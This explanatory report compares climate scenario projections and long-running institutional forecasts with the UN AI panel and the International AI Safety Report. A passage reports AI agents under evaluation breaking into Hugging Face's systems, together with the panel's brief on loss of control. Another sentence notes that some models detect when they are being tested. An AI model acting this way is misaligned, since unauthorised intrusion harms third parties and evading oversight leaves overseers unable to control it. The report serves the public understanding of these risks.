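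There are some reasons to be cautious about the result of 14 out of 17. The second test is easier to pass in one respect, because nobody knows the real heating exactly and that uncertainty makes a mismatch harder to detect. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The study also covers only global average temperature, which is easier to project than rainfall in one country. Still, a score of 0.69 over several decades is a good record, and the IPCC reproduced the comparison in its sixth assessment, in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

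### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is the most controversial scenario in climate science. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four paths for the IPCC's fifth assessment, with extra heating of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. According to Hausfather and colleagues, it was meant to bracket the plausible futures together with a low extreme. A high extreme is useful for studying the climate because strong heating produces changes that stand out from natural variation. The sixth assessment used an updated version, SSP5-8.5, in which the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100, roughly three times the present rate.

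RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which suggests it was the future to expect without new action. The IPCC gave its scenarios no probabilities, so nothing in its reports directly contradicted that reading. Thousands of studies of crops, floods and heat deaths then used RCP8.5 to show what the world would suffer without more action.

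Some researchers had disputed this use since at least 2017, arguing that the scenario needed an implausible amount of coal. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios, agreed that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

Critics took this as an admission of error. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* argues that tens of thousands of papers, and the policies that governments based on them, rest on "a foundation of sand". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues in *RCP8.5* that the scenario misinformed many costly climate rules.

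One defence of the scenario is that it was always meant as a worst case and that the world has since moved away from it. Hausfather, who has questioned RCP8.5's plausibility, accepts only part of that defence. SSP5-8.5 ends about 1.7°C warmer than the path that current policies imply. Hausfather estimates that progress in cutting emissions probably explains 0.7°C of this gap, and that the other 1.0°C exists because the high path was never very likely.

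Another reply is that very high warming remains possible, as the climate scientist Andrew Dessler argues in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*. Lower emissions can still produce a lot of warming if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate. Hausfather calculates that if the world merely kept its present policies, warming would have a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

The critics are right that studies that presented damage under RCP8.5 in 2100 as the expected result of no further climate action overstated that damage, or at least dated it too early. But "sand" goes too far, because the IPCC found that many regional patterns of change depend on how warm the world gets and not on which scenario takes it there. Research on what happens at 3°C therefore remains useful whichever path leads there. The scenario designers also wrote "implausible" rather than "impossible",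 and warned that the real future might fall outside their range.

### What changed in 2026

The new scenarios have plain names, and none assumes that there was never any climate policy. In the highest, governments abandon their existing policies, while the medium one keeps policies as they stood in 2025. The designers say that the highest is not business as usual and that the medium one is not the most likely, apparently to prevent the kind of misreading that RCP8.5 received.

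Hausfather ran all seven through a simple climate model adjusted to match the IPCC's assessment. The results from the large models are still to come.

| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
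| Medium | Policies stay as in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then large removals of CO2 | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | The fastest cuts still plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The high and very low paths illustrate the near-proportional relation. They differ by 3,510 billion tonnes of emissions and 1.7°C of warming, or 0.48°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The highest path now has half the emissions of SSP5-8.5. The lowest path has moved up because emissions did not fall after 2020, as the old one had assumed they would. The designers now regard at least a temporary rise above 1.5°C as unavoidable.

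President Donald Trump criticised federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 in an executive order of May 2025. On 16 May 2026 he posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* points out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios. Trump returned to the subject in November, after the COP31 climate summit ended without a major deal, as Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 27 November 2026* (2026) reported. He claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" the earlier science. No UN group had done so, according to Yandell's *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* (2026).

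Trump's error about who made the scenarios is common. Even *Eos*, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth scientists, headlined its article "Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario". The IPCC and the scenario designers do separate jobs, but the same people often do both. At least four of the scientists who drafted the IPCC's 2021 summary also helped to design the new scenarios.

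His larger claim, that the projections were wrong, rests on a misunderstanding of what a projection is. The statement that emissions on the scale of SSP5-8.5 would warm the world by 3.3 to 5.7°C is as well supported as it was in 2021. The designers have changed their opinion of whether people will emit that much, but the IPCC had deliberately taken no position on that question. Taking no position made the reports easier to approve, but it also let other people supply the missing probability, and the panel was blamed when they got it wrong. The same could happen with the British government's scenarios for AI, which also have no probabilities, if officials start to plan mainly for "Take-Off".

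### Which links are physics

The most certain step is the one from greenhouse gas concentrations to heating, because it depends on how gases absorb radiation, which physicists can measure in a laboratory. The steps before and after it are also physical but less certain, because how much CO2 stays in the air depends partly on forests and soils, and how much the planet warms depends heavily on clouds. No negotiation or election can change any of these relations, so experts from rival countries can test them against the same observations.

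The first two links, from a storyline to a path of emissions, depend on birth rates, the price of solar panels and the results of elections. Researchers can make their assumptions about these consistent with one another, but they cannot derive them from a scientific law. The scenarios also leave out the harm that warming would do to the economy, partly so that later studies of that harm do not count it twice. As a result, this harm does not reduce the amount of fuel people burn in the high scenario.

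Uncertainty about future emissions is now about as large as uncertainty about how the climate will respond to them. In Hausfather's results, the central estimate of warming for 2100 is 1.7°C higher in the highest emissions scenario than in the lowest. Within the highest scenario alone, uncertainty about the climate's response spans 1.8°C.

A similar chain for AI might run from investment to computing power, then to what AI can do, and from there to economic output. Forecasters have measured trends for some of these links, but unlike physical laws, the trends depend on what companies build and can change when companies change their methods. Better AI could also speed up the research that improves AI and attract more investment, so later links in the chain would affect earlier ones. Climate scientists can set the social assumptions aside, use physics for the rest and ask governments to approve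 the result, whereas anyone projecting AI would have to ask governments to accept judgements about technology and human behaviour at almost every step.

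## Have other institutions forecast technology or the economy with wide acceptance?

Companies and governments already plan using shared forecasts that depend on judgement. The chip industry followed a common roadmap for about 25 years. Energy ministries use the International Energy Agency's (IEA) outlooks, planners around the world use the United Nations' population projections, and the Congressional Budget Office forecasts the economy for the US Congress. Japan has surveyed experts about future technology since 1971. Some of these forecasts were accurate and others were badly wrong, but users did not always abandon them after large errors.

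### The chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many firms had to coordinate to keep that trend going. A new generation of chips needs purer materials, better measuring instruments and machines that print finer patterns. These come from different suppliers, who have to start work years ahead. The suppliers also need to finish at about the same time, because one late supplier holds up the rest, who have nobody to sell to until it is done.

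By the early 1990s, the pace of chip improvement was getting harder to sustain, so American chip companies agreed on a national roadmap. It later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which industry experts set out what the technology would need to achieve over the next 15 years. The aim was to spot obstacles early so that companies and researchers could work on them together, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016).

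The forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Once the roadmap gave a transistor size for a certain year, suppliers directed their research at that size, and a chip maker that ignored it risked falling behind competitors. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* describes the law as "to some extent" a self-fulfilling prophecy for the same reason. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because there was no second chip industry that worked without a roadmap. The industry's success in hitting a target is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

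The roadmap's forecasters did worse on questions where they were not setting a target. *Looking to the Future*, a 2016 trade article, compared their old predictions with the chips of that year. The industry had moved to finer patterns somewhat faster than predicted, and the forecasters had not foreseen how many functions of separate chips, such as controlling memory, would move onto the processor.

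The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors was published in July 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that the roadmap expected making transistors smaller to stop being economical after 2021. The roadmap maintained that Moore's law would continue for some time by other means, according to HPCwire, but those means, such as stacking transistors, have no single measure like size to serve as a shared target. The uses of chips had also changed, and the organisers had already replaced their 17 working groups with seven teams on subjects such as system integration, Semiconductor Digest reported. A broader roadmap for devices and whole systems, run by the engineers' association IEEE, replaced it.

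### The energy agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* calls it one of the most influential yearly publications on energy and climate trends. The *Outlook* covers every major fuel in one consistent set of figures, which few ministries could produce themselves.

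For years those figures were far too low for solar power. The main scenario of the 2015 outlook had the world adding less solar capacity each year until 2035 than it had in 2013, according to Energy Watch Group critics quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. In the 2018 outlook, yearly additions fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) pointed out. The 2025 outlook has the world adding an average of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, six to seven times the 2018 outlook's figure for 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

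Researchers who checked every one of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, though its solar projections were much too low, pv magazine reported. A ministry that wanted to know how much energy the world would need therefore had good reason to keep using the outlook, but a company deciding whether to build a solar factory did not.

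The IEA replies that it doesn't make forecasts. In *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*, it introduced the three main scenarios of its 2025 outlook with the words "none of which are forecasts". The main scenario in the 2015 and 2018 outlooks projected what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had announced. If governments later did more to support solar than they had announced, the projection could have been sound even though the world built far more solar than projected.

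This defence is hard to accept in full because the errors follow a pattern. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with the actual figures. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay roughly flat. Unexpected policies could explain an underestimate in some years, but since the same flat projection failed year after year, the agency more likely underestimated how fast a young industry grows and cuts its costs under existing policies. Researchers could settle the matter by rerunning the old projections with the policies governments actually adopted, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections for actual emissions.

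Governments can also attack a projection long before anyone can tell whether it is right. *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift* (Thomet and Hours, 2025) reports that President Donald Trump's administration criticised the International Energy Agency's oil forecasts before the 2025 outlook came out. The agency still said that oil demand might peak around 2030.

### Counting people

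The UN's population projections rest on simple accounting. Statisticians divide a country's population by age and sex, and move each group forward one year at a time:

people aged 41 next year = people aged 40 this year × share who survive + net migrants

If a country has 100,000 people aged 40, 99.8 per cent of them survive the year and 500 more arrive than leave, it will have 100,300 people aged 41 next year. For births, statisticians multiply the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age and add up the results. Repeating these steps gives a projection for any later year, so people can disagree only about the future rates of birth, death and migration.

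The UN publishes those rates, so anyone can redo the calculations. A statistician mostly reproduced the UN's totals for the 2022 edition in order to change single inputs, for example to use a newer census (freerangestats.info, *Reproducing and adapting the UN Population Projections*, 2024). A government that disagrees with the UN about its birth rate can likewise substitute its own figure and keep the rest.

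Population forecasts have a good record for the world as a whole. Eleven forecasts made since 1957 missed the world's population in 2000 by an average of 2.6 per cent, and all but one came within 4 per cent, according to Bulatao's summary of a review by the US National Research Council. In *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the council points out that a 4 per cent error over 40 years may be no bigger than the undercount in some national censuses. Our World in Data also found that most of the UN's past projections were close to the latest estimates.

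Population forecasts are this accurate partly because many of the people they cover have already been born. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060, for example, was born by 2020. Migration does not change the world total, and an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another. Errors for single countries and age groups are much larger. Keilman (1998) reviewed studies of industrialised countries and reported that earlier forecasts had been useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years ahead. More sophisticated methods had done little to improve accuracy in the few countries studied in detail.

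The UN now also publishes probabilities with its population projections. Its statisticians calculate future population many times with different plausible rates, and the spread of the results gives a range for each year. They already had probabilistic models of births and deaths, and added one for migration in the 2024 edition (UN, 2024).

### An office that publishes its errors

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the American economy each winter as a basis for its budget projections. It also evaluates its past forecasts. CBO (2023) compared those made since 1976 with forecasts from the president's administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts.

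The office calculates each error by subtracting the actual figure from its forecast. In January 2017 it predicted average growth of 2.2 per cent a year for 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6 per cent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points. To summarise many errors, the office uses the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. A lower number means the forecasts were more accurate.

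| Five-year forecasts: root mean square error, in percentage points | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output after inflation | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The office uses these past errors to estimate the uncertainty of its next forecast. In 2023 it expected growth of 1.9 per cent a year over five years, and its past error for such forecasts was 1.2 percentage points. It therefore gave a two-thirds chance that growth would be between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent. The ranges can be wide even for the near future. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), published in February, gave a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent.

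The accuracy results in the table give Congress little reason to prefer its own office's forecasts. The office ran statistical tests on 20 comparisons with the administration and was clearly more accurate in only four. In 16 comparisons with private forecasters, the office was clearly more accurate once, and so were the private forecasters. Lawmakers also have alternatives, and the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and Projections* (2025) directs them to ten sources.

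The office has a different advantage. Members of Congress can measure every bill against the same baseline, because the law requires the office to assume that existing tax and spending laws will generally stay in force. This rule sometimes makes the forecast less accurate. In early 2009 private forecasters raised their growth forecasts because they expected Congress to pass a stimulus package. The budget office had to leave the package out of its forecast, which came out shortly before the package passed in February. Congress could therefore use the forecast as a baseline for estimating what the stimulus would do.

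All three groups tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. They missed recessions, swings in the oil price and changes in the productivity trend, and for decades they predicted higher interest rates than occurred. If AI raised growth sharply, it would do so through productivity, so the office's good record in ordinary years is weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts would be then.

### Japan's surveys of experts

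The Delphi survey is the oldest method in Japan's technology planning and the closest to how people now forecast AI. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send them a summary of the answers and ask the same questions again, and they can repeat this until opinions settle. An engineer who answered 2040 might learn that half of the group chose years between 2031 and 2036, and then either choose an earlier year or stick with 2040.

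Japan has run such a survey about every five years since 1971, usually in two rounds. Each survey covers hundreds of possible developments over the next 30 years or so, and experts judge how important each development is and when it will happen. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) called the survey a basic tool for planning Japanese research policy and noted that Germany and Britain had started similar exercises. The latest survey covered 836 topics, with 6,073 experts answering the first round and 4,761 the second, according to Japan's science ministry (2025). The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reported that they rated recycling in battery production the most important topic.

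The ministry values the method because it protects respondents from pressure by people of higher status and lets them change their minds freely. Its weakness is that minority opinions disappear, so the survey may miss breakthroughs. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba measured what the second round changed. The median date shifted for about a fifth of the topics, usually becoming two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed for about half. Respondents saw one another's answers between rounds but received no other new evidence, so the narrower range shows more agreement but not necessarily more knowledge.

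Yokoo (2011) explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that the often-cited success rate of about 70 per cent for topics in the first five surveys includes those that expert panels judged "partially realized". These make up most of the 70 per cent. About 20 years after the first survey, 28 per cent of its topics had fully come true, and for the fifth survey the share was 10 per cent, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Later surveys included more basic science, which may explain some of the fall. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) checked 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found that about 70 per cent had come true at least partially.

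The panels were sometimes generous. In 1992 experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017, and in 2009 a panel judged this partially realised, eight years ahead of schedule. The evaluators did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it was often hard to say when something had happened. A planner can therefore take the 70 per cent figure as evidence that most of the topics were sensible to list, but it gives very little evidence about whether to trust the dates.

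Some of the predicted dates were poor. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep just after the questionnaire went out. Preventing the spread of cancer took longer than expected. The 1977 survey gave 1993 as the date, the 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011 depending on the panel, and the ninth survey, in 2009, put general clinical use in 2032.

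Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the archive for topics that mention AI and found 14 in the 1992 survey, none in the 2010 survey and 44 in the latest. The current wave of AI progress began within a few years of the 2010 survey. A keyword search can miss topics that describe AI in other words, but the counts closely follow the field's booms, which suggests that the organisers were asking about whatever was already attracting attention.

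### Acceptance without accuracy

Each of these forecasters served a regular user with a decision to make. Chip suppliers had to choose research targets, Congress has to estimate the cost of its bills, and Japan's government writes a new science plan every five years. Having such a user seems to matter more for acceptance than accuracy does. The IEA kept its standing even though its outlooks repeatedly underestimated solar power, and Japan has continued its survey for more than half a century without systematically checking the dates it predicted.

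The UN has the best long-range record. It projects population, which everyone agrees how to count, and has used the same basic method for decades. A stable method lets others compare one edition with the next and find which assumption was wrong. But people can stop agreeing on what to forecast, as happened with the chip industry's roadmap when transistor size was no longer a useful common target.

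A forecaster with a published record can use its past errors to set realistic uncertainty ranges, as the budget office does. A new body forecasting AI would have no past errors to use. It could still win acceptance if finance ministries needed its numbers every year, but they might then rely on untested ranges.

These institutions all lasted, so they cannot show how many others forecast a clearly defined quantity with a steady method and an open record but still found no users. They do suggest that a body for AI would first have trouble defining what it forecasts. Forecasters define AGI in several ways, and a panel deciding in 2035 whether it had arrived would be tempted to answer "partially realized."

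## What do the existing international AI panels say about the future?

Two groups of experts write international reports on AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. One, a United Nations panel, has described possible future stages of AI without giving dates or probabilities. The other writes the International AI Safety Report, which gives some figures for 2030, mostly from trends that other researchers measured and extrapolated. Governments do not approve either group's text, and neither has made its own projections of economic growth.

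### How the UN chose its panel

In September 2024 a group of experts advising the UN called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Member states agreed to the idea that month. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

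The panel's 40 members speak for themselves, not for a government or an employer. The resolution set up an open call for candidates. The UN Secretary-General drew up a list of 40, taking governments' nominations into account, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates and members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

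Each year the members must write one report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can add shorter thematic briefs. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can explain what is known about AI and jobs but cannot recommend a particular law. Military uses of AI are outside their remit. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

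Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators also could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they did not specify how the panel should set its own procedures. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the procedures.

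More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* reported that he announced the 40 people chosen on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly voted eight days later, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

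America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States called the panel an overreach by the UN and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, the Inquirer reported. Two members are nonetheless American. China and Germany also have two each, and the other 34 members each come from a different country.

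The members had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

### Future stages without dates

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which first met in March, lists three stages of future development in its preliminary report of 1 July. The short-term stage includes larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and early AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The medium-term stage includes "world models" that can reason about cause and effect, networks of agents, and robots that use AI. In the long-term stage, agents organise and improve themselves, and the technology accelerates exponentially. The panel gives no year or probability for any stage.

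Without dates, it is hard to tell whether a stage is still in the future. The panel places mainstream use of reasoning models in the short term, but five months earlier the International AI Safety Report had described reasoning systems as already mainstream.

The list's three stages also describe a single path. They include a remark that energy and good data are in short supply, but no path on which progress stops. At the launch (transcribed in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*), Bengio described several paths. He said some researchers think that AI has reached a plateau, others expect the present trend to continue, and many fear an acceleration as AI does more of the work of AI research. Some people in the companies say that this could lead to AI that improves itself within 18 months to two years. Bengio said he was agnostic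 ("I don't have a crystal ball") and advised governments to make decisions that would hold up in any of these cases.

The members are much more precise about the recent past. The panel reproduces charts from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On Epoch's index, which combines about 40 tests into one score, the best models gained 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, used to double every 6.6 months but has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024.

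The members do project that, if this last trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. "Soon" is too vague to be much help to a ministry drawing up a budget for 2030. The members also report that economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude" and that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth overall.

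According to the disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. At the United Nations briefing, Ressa described the contents more strictly, as "the minimum we all agree on", and explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half. This process suits statements about what AI has already done. Almost any estimate of what AI will do in 2035 would be contested, so the members would probably leave it out or widen it until it ruled out very little.

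### The brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief in September 2026, about an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal (one the system's makers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

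The members use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. They discuss how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents, but they do not predict a severe loss of control, nor do they treat their uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This leaves governments to estimate the likelihood themselves before deciding how much to spend on prevention.

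The brief came out within months of the incident, far faster than any IPCC assessment. But thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version.

In another press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises its "first comprehensive report in 2027". According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in New York in May 2027 where governments will discuss what to do about AI.

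### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) led a team of more than 30 writers for the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, charities, and an advisory panel of experts whom governments and international organisations had nominated. The list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

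The government nominees gave only technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report. Its writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, whereas IPCC authors must reply to their reviewers in writing. Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it as chair.

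The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition narrowed its focus to risks from the most capable AI, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It also added forecasts and scenarios to give policymakers a better idea of the range of possible outcomes.

Their clearest projection concerns software. Bengio and colleagues report that AI could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, with a success rate of 80 per cent, and that this length of task had doubled about every seven months for six years. Seven more doublings would take about four years:

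30 minutes × 2⁷ = 64 hours, or eight working days

They write that by 2030 AI could complete projects lasting several days if the trend continues. They warn that the test tasks are tidier than real work and that an 80 per cent success rate is too low for many professional uses.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every 4.6 months, the more recent rate in the UN panel's chart, the same four years would lead to tasks of about 100 working days instead of eight. Some of the evidence was also out of date on publication. The report gave just over two hours as the length of tasks that the best AI completed half the time, but METR's figure had reached 12 hours by the month the report appeared.

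The report gives two figures for the growth by 2030 in the computing power companies use to train the largest models. The chapter summary gives a 125-fold increase, and the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Both fit fivefold annual growth, which produces a 125-fold increase after three years (5³) and a 3,125-fold increase after five (5⁵), so the difference seems to come from counting three years in the summary and five in the main text.

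The writers also quote forecasts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would score 55 per cent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and the same chance that it would score 75 per cent by 2030. The UN panel reports that the top score on FrontierMath had reached 88 per cent by mid-2026. The two figures may cover somewhat different problems, but the experts' middle estimate seems to have been several years too late. The forecast had a number and a date, so its error is easy to see, but nobody could check the UN panel's three stages this way.

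In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, while superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments, gave 8 per cent.

Four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, describe AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing at its present rate or accelerating. A shortage of energy, data or money could cause a slowdown. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so companies might cut back if revenue disappoints. Progress could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

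Bengio and colleagues find "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". Officials must judge for themselves how much to prepare for each trajectory, as they must with the British government's scenarios.

### How the two compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the text? | The panel, made up of governments; scientists write it | The 40 members are responsible for it; the UN holds the copyright | The chair is responsible for it; the British Crown holds the copyright |
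| Do governments approve it? | Yes: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | No, but the General Assembly appoints the members | No, but governments nominate advisers who comment on a draft |
| How often does it appear? | Every six to seven years | Every year, with briefs in between | About once a year so far |
| Does it contain quantified projections? | Yes, to 2100, for each emissions scenario | None of its own with dates; it reproduces trends and cites others' economic forecasts | Some for AI capabilities to 2030, from other researchers' trends |

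The Safety Report comes closest to the dated, quantified projections that a treasury would need, but its projections cover software and computing power, not output or tax revenue. No government has agreed to start from its figures, so it lacks the IPCC's standing. The UN panel has closer ties to governments, but they approved its members and not its findings, so even a country that voted for the appointments can reject any number the panel publishes. Although the United States had voted against the appointments, Ressa told reporters that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

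The two AI reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir belong to the UN panel and were senior advisers on the Safety Report, which the UN panel's report cites repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

### Disputes over members and definitions

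Several criticisms concern who sits on the UN panel. According to United Nations records, Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so Oweke doubts that the panel can be free of industry influence. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

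A panel on AI can hardly avoid all such ties, since private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and employ many of the people who understand them best. The IPCC keeps its experts' conflict-of-interest forms confidential too. But governments can challenge each sentence of the IPCC's summary, a check they don't have on the UN panel. Clear working rules would help make up for this. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

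*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) also criticizes the panel's definition of AI, comparing it with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives" and described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the reference to design in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this wording will overlook the people responsible for AI.

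This criticism is too strong for the report as a whole. Elsewhere the members identify decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and they discuss the power of a few companies at length. But it does apply to their account of the future, in which the three stages seem to arrive by themselves, with no choice by a company or government that would bring one about sooner or prevent it. Climate scenarios, by contrast, start from what people might do, such as burning more coal or abandoning climate policy. Bengio made a similar point about AI at the launch, calling it "not some God-given thing" and saying that societies can steer it through rules and incentives.

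### Should description come first?

A reporter at the United Nations briefing suggested that the IPCC had focused on explaining the science 30 years ago and that this "didn't work". Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the example of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the AI panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue.

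This is a good reason to leave out recommendations, but not projections. "If computing power keeps growing at this rate, AI will be able to do these tasks by 2030" is a factual claim that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen. Resolution 79/325 does not rule out such claims either, since its mandate is to synthesize existing research, which includes many forecasts.

A better reason to start with description is that nobody can yet measure AI very well. The panel points out that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, that they score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, and that some can detect when they are being tested. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Economic evidence comes mainly from rich countries and large firms, although two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. Any projection based on these measurements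 would share their faults. Ressa said that if statisticians had access to companies' data, they could measure the effects on jobs and output "instead of forecasting across an order of magnitude".

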